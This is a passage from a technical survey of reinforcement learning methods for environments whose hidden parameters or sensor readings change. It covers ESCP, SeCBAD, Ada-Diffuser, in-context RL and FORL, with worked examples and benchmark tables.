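Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, also train the encoder together with a world model, but theirs feeds the latent $z$ directly into the predictions. One network encodes the state $s$ as a vector $x$. Another, $D$, predicts the next such vector from $x$, the action and $z$, and a third, $R$, predicts the reward. They are trained together to minimise

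$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\Big(\lVert D(\hat x_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-x_{t+h+1}\rVert^2+\lVert R(\hat x_{t+h},a_{t+h},z)-r_{t+h}\rVert^2\Big)$$

The model predicts $H=5$ steps, starting from a real state and then using its own output, $\hat x$, as the input to the next step. A slightly heavier load may barely alter one step, but its effect can build up over five, which strengthens the training signal for the encoder to represent it. The model also avoids the difficulty with LILAC's decoder, which had to reproduce the raw state. The encoder processes each transition separately and averages the results, so it ignores the order of the transitions. Nakhaei and colleagues add a contrastive loss of the same form as DORA's, without the debias loss, and train the policy with IQL.

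The next table separates the two losses. The number before each arrow is the mean return in new environments within the training range, and the number after it is the mean return in a range excluded from training. All three versions use encoded states, and the agent has a few episodes to gather context.

| Task | What varies | Contrastive loss only | Temporal consistency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
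| Cheetah-speed | Target speed | 727 → 755 | 395 → 487 | 764 → 968 |
| Walker-speed | Target speed | 842 → 783 | 522 → 508 | 836 → 833 |
| Cheetah-LS | Torso length and target speed | 938 → 865 | 942 → 867 | 945 → 861 |
| Walker-LS | Torso length and target speed | 948 → 793 | 905 → 757 | 935 → 792 |

Temporal consistency alone works poorly when only the reward varies, even though the encoder takes rewards as input and the loss includes them. A likely reason is that the reward is a single number, while most of the loss comes from the encoded state, a vector of 512 numbers whose dynamics are the same for every goal.

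Adding temporal consistency to the contrastive loss helps most on Cheetah-speed, where the speeds left out of training lie between the trained ones, so the agent only has to interpolate. It doesn't help in the two tasks where torso length varies. The left-out values in those tasks lie beyond the trained range, as they would for a machine that keeps wearing down.

Much of the method's advantage over FOCAL comes from encoding the state, not from a better latent. On Cheetah-LS, ordinary FOCAL scored 852 and the full method scored 945, but FOCAL scored 940 when given the same encoded states. On tasks where only the physics varies, the full method's gains over ordinary FOCAL were modest. Without any earlier episodes for context, the full method scored 578 on Walker-friction and FOCAL scored 522, and both scored 474 when friction was outside the training range.

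Nakhaei and colleagues also estimated where the world model's errors came from by training extra networks with access to the true environment. On most tasks, the largest share came from the latent, so inferring the environment was still the weakest step.

### Logs from operators who were always skilled

The data in these 2026 experiments come from agents that started out acting randomly and improved with practice, and DORA's replay buffers also come from agents in training. So each environment's log probably includes clumsy actions that also occur in the others, like the rare exchanged pushes at the two sites. This overlap lets an encoder distinguish differences in the environment from differences in the agent's behaviour.

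A log from operators who were skilled from the first day could lack pushes that would suit a load other than the current one. An organisation that is still collecting data can easily add some by asking each operator to make such a push occasionally, as long as it is safe. Once collection has ended, a better loss function can't replace the missing pushes.

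## How does an agent follow changes that happen during an episode?

Most of the methods so far infer one value of the hidden parameter for a whole episode. But a delivery robot can drive from dry pavement onto ice during an episode, and its context then mixes evidence from two environments. A longer context averages out more noise but keeps outdated evidence longer, which is the same tradeoff as in choosing how much old data to keep.

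Suppose every step of the load example gives an estimate of the mass with a random error of standard deviation 0.2, and the agent averages the last $n$ estimates. While the mass is constant, the typical error is $0.2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.1 for $n = 4$ and 0.025 for $n = 64$. If the mass jumps from 1 to 2, the four-step average contains only new readings after four steps, but the 64-step average is still off by 0.5 after 32. The best $n$ depends on how often the mass jumps. If it switches between 1 and 2 every 50 steps, $n = 3$ gives the smallest mean squared error. If it switches every 1,000 steps, the best choice is $n = 11$.

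These windows are short because each step gives a direct estimate of the mass. A robot usually needs more steps to recognise its conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tested a policy that reads its own recent observations and actions, in winds outside its training range. A history of 50 steps gave the highest average return. According to the paper, shorter histories contain too little information to distinguish the conditions reliably, while longer ones may distract the agent.

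### ESCP: a fixed limit on memory

Traces of an old environment can remain in a recurrent network's memory long after a change. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy*, addressed this with ESCP, an online method that later served as a baseline for DORA. ESCP truncates the history so that only recent steps can affect the latent. DORA's encoder, which follows changes every 50 steps, also uses only recent steps.

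With so little evidence, the latent has to settle quickly. ESCP therefore trains the encoder to give nearly the same latent to all contexts from one environment. The encoder could do this by giving every environment the same latent, which would be useless, so ESCP also maximises the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the environments' latents. For example, if two environments have latents with similarity $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which is zero when the latents coincide and grows as they move apart.

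Luo and colleagues tested ESCP in a grid world and on five simulated movement tasks, with changes inside and outside the training range. It adapted about ten times faster than earlier methods in the grid world, and its returns were at least as high.

### SeCBAD: estimating the time since the last change

A fixed limit discards good evidence when nothing has changed. A window that grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a jump would be better. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SeCBAD, which uses such a window. SeCBAD assumes that the hidden parameter stays constant for a random number of steps and then jumps to a new value that doesn't depend on the old one. Network bandwidth, for example, often stays near one level for a while before moving abruptly to another.

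SeCBAD estimates the hidden parameter jointly with $G_t$, the number of steps in the current stretch. If it knew $G_t$, it could infer the parameter from the last $G_t$ steps and ignore the rest. Because it doesn't, it keeps a probability for every possible value and updates them all at each step. If the chance of a change is a constant $h$ per step, the update is

$$p(G_t=i+1,\ \text{data}_t)=p(G_{t-1}=i,\ \text{data}_{t-1})\,(1-h)\,\ell_i$$

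$$p(G_t=1,\ \text{data}_t)=h\,\ell_0\sum_k p(G_{t-1}=k,\ \text{data}_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the probability of the latest observation given the previous $i$ steps of the same stretch, and $\ell_0$ is its probability when nothing is known about the new conditions. The first line covers a stretch that continues, and the second covers a new one. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probability of each stretch length.

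For example, suppose a load is either light or heavy. At each step there is a 10% chance of a "change", after which both masses are equally likely, so the mass can stay the same. The agent always pushes equally hard and measures the speed as fast or slow. The reading is fast 90% of the time for a light load and slow 90% of the time for a heavy one. After 20 steps with 18 fast readings, the agent is practically certain that the load is light. For simplicity, assume it is also certain that the load hasn't changed so far. The next reading is slow.

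If nothing has changed, the probability of this reading is 0.1, so the old stretch gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a new stretch has begun, the probability of the reading is 0.5, so the new stretch gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that a new stretch has begun is therefore 0.05/(0.09 + 0.05), or 36%. The table also shows the result after the next reading.

| | After one slow reading | After a second slow reading | After a fast reading instead |
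|---|---|---|---|
| No change since the slow readings began | 64% | 16% | 83% |
| Last change came with the first slow reading | 36% | 71% | 9% |
| Last change came with the latest reading | – | 13% | 8% |
| Load is heavy | 32% | 82% | 5% |

Two slow readings are enough to change which mass the agent considers more likely, but a single misleading one has little lasting effect. If the agent instead pooled the whole episode, its 18 fast and two slow readings would favour the light load by $9^{16}$ to 1, and it would need 16 more slow readings to consider both masses equally likely.

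In SeCBAD, a recurrent encoder infers a latent from each candidate stretch, and a decoder uses it to compute $\ell_i$. The full method would combine the latents of all stretches, weighted by their probabilities. For simplicity, the policy receives only the latent for the most probable stretch. In the example, such a policy would still treat the load as light after one slow reading. After two, it would assign a probability of 99% to the load being heavy, instead of 82%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that this simplification reduced performance only slightly.

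SeCBAD did better overall than three other approaches on five simulated movement tasks whose target direction, speed or position jumped during the episode. VariBAD assumes one hidden parameter per episode, so it has to reconstruct steps from every stretch with the same latent, which can push that latent towards an average of the stretches. An ordinary recurrent policy and the method from *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* did fairly well when one step was enough to reveal the new target, but much worse when it took several. In a simulated video-call task, where the agent had to estimate the available bandwidth, SeCBAD came close to an oracle that was told the network conditions.

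SeCBAD assumes that the environment stays constant between changes, which fits jumps better than drift. If friction rises slightly at every step, no stretch is constant, and the method has to treat the rise as a series of small, unrelated jumps. This may not matter much when the steps are tiny. In one test episode, the target direction hardly moved at a change, and SeCBAD merged the stretches on either side. But it can't use the trend of a drift to predict the next value.

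### What must change for offline training

ESCP and SeCBAD both learned online. SeCBAD trains its policy with PPO, which needs fresh experience from the current policy, so an offline version would need a different algorithm, such as CQL, which DORA uses.

Offline training also makes the encoder more likely to learn the operator's habits because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a fixed dataset covers few states and actions. SeCBAD is partly protected because $\ell_i$ measures how the environment responded to an action, not how likely the operator was to choose it, but SeCBAD's encoder still takes the actions as input.

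Unfamiliar actions can also make SeCBAD infer a change that didn't happen. If the learned policy pushes harder than any operator in the log did, the decoder may predict the result badly, which gives the current stretch a low $\ell_i$. The prediction for a new stretch is vaguer, so it may fit the result better and lead SeCBAD to infer that the load had changed. An offline learner can't correct its decoder with new pushes, so it has to keep the policy close to the logged actions or make the decoder's predictions less confident where data is scarce.

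The log must also contain some changes within episodes, or there will be no data to estimate $h$ from. During training, SeCBAD uses noisy measurements related to the hidden parameter, such as the true bandwidth, which a simulator can provide. An offline learner would have these measurements only if someone had recorded them.

### Ada-Diffuser: a hidden parameter that can change at every step

*Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't assume that the hidden parameter $z_t$ stays constant for stretches of an episode. The parameter can change at every step according to a rule $p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$. This is the dynamic-parameter MDP, except that the parameter changes between steps rather than between episodes.

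Their theorem concerns how much data is needed to infer $z_t$. Write $x_t$ for the state and action at step $t$. Under three assumptions, the distribution of the data determines the posterior

$$p(z_t\mid x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t,x_{t+1})$$

up to an invertible relabelling of $z_t$. In the load example, the learner might recover $1/m$ instead of the mass $m$. This makes no difference to a policy, because each value of $1/m$ corresponds to exactly one mass, but an engineer would need some loads of known mass to convert the latent into kilograms.

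The theorem doesn't guarantee that four observations reveal the hidden parameter exactly, because the correct posterior may still be wide if the readings are noisy. It also assumes unlimited data, so an operator can't use it to work out how large a log has to be.

One assumption is that the next state, action, reward and hidden parameter depend only on the current ones. A motor that heats up over several minutes violates this assumption if its temperature is neither observed nor part of $z_t$. Feng and colleagues add that the theory still holds under a weaker version.

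Another assumption is that different causes lead to different distributions of observations. In particular, two different beliefs about the hidden parameter must never give the same prediction for the next observation. This can fail if the observations are too coarse. Suppose a sensor reads "fast" 90% of the time with a light load, 50% with a medium one and 10% with a heavy one. An agent that knows the load is medium and an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be light or heavy both expect a fast reading half the time, so the readings can't distinguish the two beliefs. A precise speed sensor would solve the problem. The assumption also requires neighbouring observations to carry information about each other.

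The remaining assumption concerns the ratio

$$k=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},z_t)\;p(\bar x_t\mid \bar x_{t-1},z_t)}{p(\bar x_t\mid x_{t-1},z_t)\;p(x_t\mid \bar x_{t-1},z_t)}$$

where $x_{t-1}$ and $\bar x_{t-1}$ are two possible starting points, and $x_t$ and $\bar x_t$ two possible outcomes. The ratio measures how strongly the outcome depends on the starting point. Any two values of the hidden parameter must give different ratios for some choice of these points. Mass meets this condition, because a harder push raises the speed of a light load more than that of a heavy one. But wind may not. If it adds the same amount to the next velocity whatever the robot does, and the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread, the wind cancels out of $k$.

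Feng and colleagues call their assumptions mild and report that these assumptions hold in simulated robot data with changing wind, where the physics is more complicated than in this example. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may be able to infer the wind even when they fail. Feng and colleagues also found that the assumptions hold more clearly when the hidden parameter affects the dynamics more strongly. Slow wear is therefore a hard case, at least early on.

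The theorem also doesn't guarantee that $z_t$ describes only the environment. The observations include actions, so if an operator has hidden moods that affect the actions, $z_t$ may partly represent the mood.

### Inferring the present without seeing the future

The posterior includes $x_{t+1}$, an observation from after the step in question, because a single reading often has more than one explanation. In the Bayesian example, the first slow reading could have come from noise or a heavy load, and the heavy load became the more likely explanation only after the next reading. The later observation is in the log during training, but it isn't available yet when the deployed agent has to act.

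Ada-Diffuser infers $z_t$ with two networks. The prior network predicts it from the previous latent alone, while the posterior network infers it from a short block of observations, including the next one. The two networks first train together on a loss of the same form as LILAC's.

The latent then guides a diffusion model, which generates a plan by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The plan is a sequence of future actions, with or without the future states. Later steps are more uncertain, so they carry more noise. With four steps and a maximum noise level of 100, the levels are 25, 50, 75 and 100. One round of denoising lowers them to 0, 25, 50 and 75, so the first step is finished while the others still contain noise.

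During training, a refinement procedure denoises every step twice, first with the prior network's latent and then with the posterior network's. An extra loss penalises the model unless the second result is better than the first by a set margin. This trains the posterior network to extract useful information from the later observation.

During deployment, zig-zag sampling replaces the missing observation with a prediction:

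1. The prior network proposes a latent for step $t$.
2. The diffusion model uses it to remove most of the noise from step $t$ of the plan, while step $t+1$ stays noisier.
3. The posterior network reads the finished earlier steps and these two unfinished ones, and produces a better latent.
4. The diffusion model finishes step $t$ with the new latent and moves on to the next step.

Feng and colleagues tested the latent by using it to predict the true wind with a linear model. The mean squared error was 0.18 for the full method, 0.23 without zig-zag sampling and 0.28 without refinement. When the posterior network had access to the real future, the error fell to 0.12. The error was therefore 50% higher with predicted futures than with real ones, though Feng and colleagues describe this gap as small.

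Some gap is unavoidable because the model predicts the observation from the past, so the prediction can't contain evidence of a gust that has only just begun. The agent can detect such a sudden change only after it receives a real observation. Zig-zag sampling probably helps because it gives the posterior network the kind of input it was trained on and makes the latent consistent with the plan.

### Ada-Diffuser's results

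The table shows returns on four movement tasks, averaged over five training runs (higher is better). MetaDiffuser is an earlier diffusion planner that learns a latent from data on many environments.

| Robot | What changes | When | MetaDiffuser | Ada-Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Wind | Between episodes | −95.3 ± 7.4 | −68.9 ± 7.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Wind | At every step | −105.6 ± 14.5 | −73.5 ± 8.7 |
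| Half-cheetah | Target speed | Between episodes | −62.6 ± 11.1 | −45.8 ± 9.5 |
| Four-legged robot | Target direction | Between episodes | 229.4 ± 32.6 | 285.3 ± 24.5 |

Only one of these tasks has changes within an episode, and Ada-Diffuser performed only slightly worse on it than on the task where the wind changed only between episodes. It clearly outperformed MetaDiffuser on both wind tasks. Its advantage on the target-direction task is uncertain because the strongest competitor scored 266.7 ± 28.1. That competitor was a diffusion planner with the inference module of DynaMITE, an earlier method for changing environments.

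On the task with wind that changed at every step, removing the latent lowered the return from −73.5 to −103.5. Freezing the inference networks after the first tenth of training gave a worse return, −110.4. Making the latent six times its normal size gave −102.4, hardly better than having no latent.

The manipulation experiments used simulated robot arms. On LIBERO, a set of household tasks, the success rate was 93.4% with the latent and 89.3% without it. These tasks weren't designed to include a changing hidden parameter, and Feng and colleagues think the latent captured leftover variation, such as noise in the demonstrators' actions. The result is therefore evidence that the latent helps to model the data, but not that a robot arm could follow a changing load.

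A context of four observations is enough in theory, but Feng and colleagues usually used blocks of 6 to 20 steps because training was more stable. Even longer blocks made the latent less accurate and lowered returns, which they attribute to redundant information or harder training.

### Sequence models that adapt with frozen weights

The methods above use a separate component to infer the hidden parameter. In-context reinforcement learning leaves this to a single large sequence model, usually a transformer. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines the approach as adaptation in which the model's weights stay fixed and only its context changes. The context may contain past states, actions and rewards, demonstrations, or memories retrieved from a database.

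Algorithm distillation, from 2023, trains such a model on the complete learning histories of other agents, from their early, unskilled episodes to their later, skilled ones. The model learns to predict the next action from everything before it in the history, and to do this well, it has to reproduce how the original agent improved. In a new task, it can improve from one episode to the next without any change to its weights. The training requires logs of agents improving, which are unusual, and a controller that performed equally well for ten years doesn't produce them.

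A decision-pretrained transformer learns from examples that each contain a context from one task, a current state and a good action for that state. The contexts can come from weak policies, but the action labels must come from someone or something that knows the task. After training, the model infers the task from its context and chooses an action accordingly. An ordinary log has only the operator's own actions as labels, so the method depends on how good those actions were.

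Both methods can approximate Bayesian inference. In Run and Ding's notation, an ideal agent's belief about a task $\xi$, given a context $C$, is

$$b(\xi)\;\propto\;p(\xi)\prod_{(o,a,r,o')\in C}p_\xi(o',r\mid o,a)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are successive observations. The product treats every step in the context as evidence about the same task, and their order doesn't matter. This is correct while the environment is stable. After a change, it leads to the same mistake as pooling the whole episode in the load example, where 16 slow readings were needed to cancel the old evidence.

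A transformer doesn't have to follow this formula, but if all its training tasks were stable, its training data contains no cases in which old evidence became wrong. Run and Ding warn that algorithm distillation on such histories may teach a model to keep relying on older behaviour that earned high rewards. Removing episodes with low returns, as many developers would, can make this worse, because these may be the ones that show a formerly good policy failing after a change.

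The architecture also matters. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that linear self-attention, a simplified form of the transformer's main operation, mixes information from the whole prompt uniformly, regardless of order or task boundaries. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) studies a version that gradually forgets at a rate set by a factor $\lambda$, where $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary linear attention. Suppose a prompt has 100 steps and the environment changed just before the last ten. With $\lambda=1$, those ten steps have 10% of the total weight, but with $\lambda=0.9$ they have 65%. A fixed factor involves the same compromise as a fixed window. The architecture that the paper simplifies can set a different factor for each item, so it could in principle forget quickly after a change and slowly at other times.

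### When old evidence stops being valid

Run and Ding describe the underlying problem as one of context validity. An item in the context is valid if using it leads to better decisions in the current environment than ignoring it. They measure this as

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb E\big[Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t\mid C_t\setminus\{c\})\big]$$

which is the change in expected return when item $c$ is present. A negative value means that the item does harm.

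Under this definition, old evidence can still be valid, because earlier conditions can return, as they may have done in the pediatrics data. Even a highly rewarded episode from a minute ago can be invalid if the goal has just moved.

The measure can understate the influence of repetitive evidence. If a context contains 18 fast readings from a light load, removing one of them hardly affects the agent's belief, so each has a $\nu_t$ near zero. Together, though, they may keep the agent from noticing a heavy load. Removing whole blocks of old evidence is a better test.

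Two of the failures that Run and Ding list are especially relevant to drift. In stale imitation, a model copies behaviour that succeeded before the change. In context inertia, it responds late to new evidence because there is so much old evidence. A longer context can therefore help or hurt. Run and Ding recommend comparing a full history, a recent history, and a history cut at the true change point, all under the same schedule of changes. If performance improves when the history is cut, outdated evidence was harming the agent.

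### Tests with changes inside the context

In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) tested a frozen transformer on rewards that changed within its context. In each round, the agent chose one of ten actions, each described by 32 numbers. The reward was the action's match with a hidden vector, plus noise, all multiplied by $\cos(2\pi bt)$, where $t$ is the round and $b$ sets the frequency. Whenever the cosine changed sign, the best action became the worst, so earlier rewards were misleading about which action to choose.

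The transformer was trained with four values of $b$ between 0.005 and 0.02, then tested on 0.018 and 0.025. At these test values, the rewards completed a cycle about every 56 and 40 rounds, respectively, so each run of 200 rounds contained several reversals. The transformer matched or beat two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. It did about as well as versions of these algorithms that restart when they detect a change, and sometimes better.

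This shows that a model with fixed weights can cope with evidence that becomes outdated. However, the transformer had trained on similar cycles, so unlike the standard algorithms, it could learn to expect the reversals. It would probably do worse with irregular jumps. In a second test, rewards were between 0 and 1 except in two periods of about 50 rounds, when they rose to between 3 and 4. The transformer did well even though it had never seen such a rise in training. But if the rise didn't change how the actions ranked, as scaling wouldn't, the old evidence about which action was best remained valid.

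Chen, Ito and Imaizumi also proved that a transformer can represent the standard remedies for outdated evidence, which are to use windows of different lengths and to restart after detecting a change. With enough training data, its dynamic regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{JT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $J$ counts the stable stretches and $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. This is the best possible rate. But the amount of data needed grows as $T^3\log T$. For 200 rounds, that is about 42 million training sequences, multiplied by an unknown constant, while the experiment used 100,000 samples for each value of $b$.

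In these tests, the agent's action affects only the immediate reward. A robot on ice has a harder problem, because it may fall before it gathers enough evidence to adapt. Run and Ding note that many evaluations of in-context agents measure only performance on new tasks or improvement with longer prompts. An agent can do well on both measures and still fail when friction changes halfway through an episode.

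## What if the sensors drift while the environment stays the same?

When a sensor drifts, the agent misreads its own state, though its actions still have the same effects. A robot whose position reading is two metres off will choose actions that would be right two metres away, and may push against a wall while its readings show open floor.

Ada and colleagues built FORL (Forecasting in Non-stationary Offline RL) for this problem in 2025. FORL trains on data with correct readings. In episode $j$ after deployment, the agent observes

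$$o_t = s_t + b^j$$

where $s_t$ is the true state and $b^j$ an unknown offset. The offset stays the same throughout the episode and changes before the next one. The dynamics and the reward stay as they were in training, and the change in the offset is passive.

An agent can't determine both its state and the offset from a single observation. A position reading of 7 fits a true position of 7 with no offset, a true position of 8 with an offset of −1, and infinitely many other pairs. The agent can't use its starting position to find the offset either, because FORL's test episodes begin at random positions. This makes the problem harder than it often is in practice. A robot that always starts from the same charging dock could calculate the offset by comparing its first reading with the dock's known position.

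Within an episode, however, the offset cancels out of the difference between two readings:

$$o_t-o_{t-1}=(s_t+b^j)-(s_{t-1}+b^j)=s_t-s_{t-1}$$

The agent can therefore tell exactly how far it has moved, even though it can't tell where it is.

### What a collision reveals

Suppose a corridor runs from position 0 to position 10, with a wall at each end. A robot tries to move one unit to the right three times, and its readings are 7, 8, 9 and 9. The last attempt produced no movement, so the robot must be at the right-hand wall. Its true position is 10 but the reading is 9, so the offset is −1. For the rest of the episode, the robot can correct each reading by adding 1.

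Suppose there is also a partition at position 4. The same readings fit a robot at the partition, with an offset of 5, as well as they fit a robot at the end wall. A longer run could show which is right, because a robot that moves five units before it stops can't have been in the left-hand room, which is only four units long. Otherwise the robot needs other evidence about the offset, such as its past values. If the offset was between −2 and 0 in each of the last twenty episodes, the end wall is much more likely.

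FORL uses one network to infer the agent's possible positions from its recent movements, and another to forecast the offset using data from earlier episodes.

### How FORL estimates the state

A diffusion model supplies the possible positions. Its input is the history $\tau$ of the last $w$ actions and the movements that followed them, where $w$ is 128 or 256 in the D4RL mazes. In training, Ada and colleagues take a true state $s$ from the dataset, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, and have the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict that noise:

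$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon,\ \tau,\ n\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the stage of the noising process, and $\bar\alpha_n$ sets how much of the true state remains at that stage. After deployment, the model turns pure noise into a state that fits the history, and fifty runs give fifty candidates. An ordinary network trained to predict position by minimizing squared error would do badly because it would average the two possibilities in the corridor and put the robot at position 7, in the middle of a room, where nothing could have stopped it. The history contains only differences, so the training data needn't include any offsets.

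The forecasts come from *Lag-Llama* (2023), a transformer trained on 7,965 time series from fields such as energy, transport and economics. It predicts a probability distribution for the next value of a series from its past values, and it can forecast a new series without further training. Because it handles one series at a time, FORL gives it the past offsets for each state dimension separately, then samples possible offsets for each coming episode. Subtracting each sampled offset from the current reading gives a second set of possible states.

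For the first $w$ steps of an episode, there isn't enough history for the diffusion model, so the agent subtracts the average forecast. After that, a rule called dimension-wise closest match combines the two sets. In each dimension $d$, with candidates $x_i$ from the diffusion model and $y_j$ from the forecasts, the estimate is the forecast that lies closest to any candidate:

$$\tilde s_d=y_{j^*,d},\qquad j^*=\arg\min_j\ \min_i\ |x_{i,d}-y_{j,d}|$$

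In the corridor, suppose the diffusion model proposes positions 3.9, 4.1 and 10.0, and the forecasts imply 8.5, 9.2 and 9.9. The forecast of 9.9 becomes the estimate because it is closest to a proposed position, 10.0. Averaging the forecasts would have given 9.2. With many samples, the closest pair is most likely to occur where both sets are dense, so using this rule is roughly like drawing from the product of the two distributions.

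The rule can only draw on the positions the forecasts imply, so if all the forecasts are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. It also treats the dimensions separately. If the candidates in a maze are (2, 8) and (8, 2), it could combine the first coordinate of one with the second of the other and return (2, 2), which may be inside a wall.

Ada and colleagues compared the rule with several alternatives. The strongest alternative averages all the forecasts, weighting each by how densely the diffusion candidates surround it. It scored higher than the rule on three of the five D4RL mazes, but much lower on a fourth (16.2 against 38.8) and on a robot-arm task (8.2 against 45.7). Choosing the closest match is therefore more dependable.

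### Why removing noise doesn't remove an offset

Before FORL, work on bad sensor readings in offline learning dealt mainly with noise. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) trained a diffusion model to clean each reading, using the last action and its own estimates of earlier states. On a simulated hopping robot, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the score of one offline policy from 95.7 to 25.9, and DMBP raised it back to 85.9. The method also worked with errors chosen to do the most harm and with missing sensors.

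A constant offset is harder for such a method to detect, because the earlier estimates contain the same error as the new reading. If a robot at position 8 has a reading of 7 and moves one unit to the right, both the expected and actual readings are 8, so the error goes unnoticed until the robot hits something. According to Ada and colleagues, DMBP relies on a correct state at the start of the episode and does poorly without one. In their tests, they therefore subtracted the average forecast first and then used DMBP to clean up the result.

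### Results on eight tasks

Six of the tasks come from D4RL and two from OGBench, a newer benchmark. In the maze2d tasks, a ball rolls through a maze, and in the antmaze tasks, a four-legged robot walks through one. In all of these maze tasks, the offsets distort both position coordinates. The other two tasks use robot arms. The offsets distort two joint angles in the kitchen task and 17 readings in the cube task.

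The offsets follow five real datasets, four on electricity demand or consumption and one on exchange rates. At full size, they are scaled to the range of the states in each task, so the error can be a sizeable fraction of the maze's width, far larger than most calibration errors. The OGBench tasks use offsets at half and a quarter of full size.

Each score in the table is an average over the five datasets, with five random seeds for each, and higher is better. All methods in a row use the same trained policy. The D4RL policies come from Diffusion Q-learning, an offline method that represents the policy as a diffusion model, and the OGBench policies come from a related method.

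| Task | Policy alone | Forecast only | Forecast + DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| maze2d-large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| antmaze-umaze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| antmaze-medium | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| antmaze-large | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |
| cube (OGBench) | 0.1 | 5.2 | – | 45.7 |
| antmaze-large (OGBench) | 12.0 | 21.2 | – | 42.2 |

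Across the five D4RL mazes, the average score is 11 for the policy alone, 29 with forecasting and 54 with FORL. Adding DMBP to the forecasts raises the average only to 30, even though Ada and colleagues chose the DMBP noise setting that did best in testing. The agent's own movements evidently contain much information that neither the forecasts nor DMBP can provide.

FORL's benefit depends on how good the forecasts are. On one of the electricity datasets, it reduced the average error in the estimated state by 56.5% compared with forecasting alone. On exchange rates, where the forecasts were worst, the reduction was only 4.3%. This is expected, because FORL's rule must choose among the forecasts.

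The exchange-rate forecasts were poor, although *Lag-Llama* did well on such data in its own tests, with an error of 0.011 compared with 0.008 for the best models trained specifically on exchange rates. Exchange rates usually move by a small percentage, so a forecast can be close to the actual rate and still miss most of the movement. Ada and colleagues rescale each series by its past range, which turns small movements into large offsets. Also, of their five data sources, only exchange rates were among the seven datasets that Lag-Llama's developers held out for testing. Lag-Llama's training data included energy series, so it may already have been trained on some of the electricity data.

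The gain in the kitchen task is small, from 18.1 to 21.3, and on two of the five datasets FORL did worse than the policy alone (12.0 against 16.6, and 10.3 against 18.5). Part of the reason may be that an arm moving freely through the air has no collisions to learn from, though FORL helped a great deal in the cube task, which also uses an arm. Unlike the kitchen readings, the cube readings include the position of the hand as well as the joint angles. How far the hand moves when a joint turns depends on the joint's angle, so you can learn something about the true angles from the movements alone. The offsets in the cube task were also smaller.

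### Without past offsets

FORL's forecasts require the true offsets of earlier episodes. Ada and colleagues assume these become known after every $P$ episodes, and FORL then forecasts the offsets for the next $P$. They also tested what happens if the past offsets never become known. In the table, "movements only" means the policy acts on a state from the diffusion model. "Estimated history" means Lag-Llama makes forecasts from the diffusion model's estimates of past offsets, and the closest-match rule combines these forecasts with new candidates.

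| Task | Policy alone | Movements only | Estimated history | FORL with true past offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 10.0 | 57.1 | 35.4 | 74.1 |
| maze2d-large | 3.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| antmaze-umaze | 16.1 | 53.6 | 48.1 | 75.1 |
| antmaze-medium | 18.9 | 5.0 | 33.7 | 48.7 |
| antmaze-large | 6.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 34.6 |

Using only movements gives an average of 27, about the same as forecasting from the true past offsets. But on antmaze-medium, the policy did much worse with the diffusion model than with the uncorrected readings. If several parts of a maze fit the recent movements, the model's estimate may jump between them from one step to the next, and the policy then changes direction each time. The estimated history worked better on that task, perhaps because a forecast stays the same for the whole episode, which keeps the estimate steady.

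Records of past offsets make a large difference in the large mazes. FORL scores 38.8 and 34.6 with them, while neither version without them reaches 12. A large maze has more places that look alike, so the agent's movements are consistent with more possible locations.

### Offsets that change during an episode or vary in size

In another test, the offset changed every 50 steps. Average scores over the four mazes were 17 for the policy alone, 33 for movements alone, 47 for forecasting and 61 for FORL. Forecasting and FORL both scored higher than they did with constant offsets on the same mazes (34 and 58), even though this test was supposed to be harder. A bad forecast for a constant offset spoils the whole episode, while one for a 50-step stretch leaves the agent other chances to reach the goal. The true offsets also became known after every episode in this test, so the forecasts didn't have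 to reach as far ahead.

Ada and colleagues describe the differences between readings as unaffected by the offset even here. That is true within each stretch but not at the moment of change, when the difference also contains the change in the offset:

$$o_t-o_{t-1}=s_t-s_{t-1}+(b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}})$$

A history of 128 steps contains two or three of these false movements, and a history of 256 contains five or six. The diffusion model's training data contained no such jumps. An agent could use them to estimate how much the offset changed. If a robot can move at most 0.1 units per step and its reading jumps by 3, the offset has changed by between 2.9 and 3.1. A method that tracked these jumps could carry its position estimate across the change, but FORL does not do this. On one maze, with offsets from Australian electricity demand, the forecasts hurt performance. FORL scored 17.8,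 while using movements alone scored 55.7.

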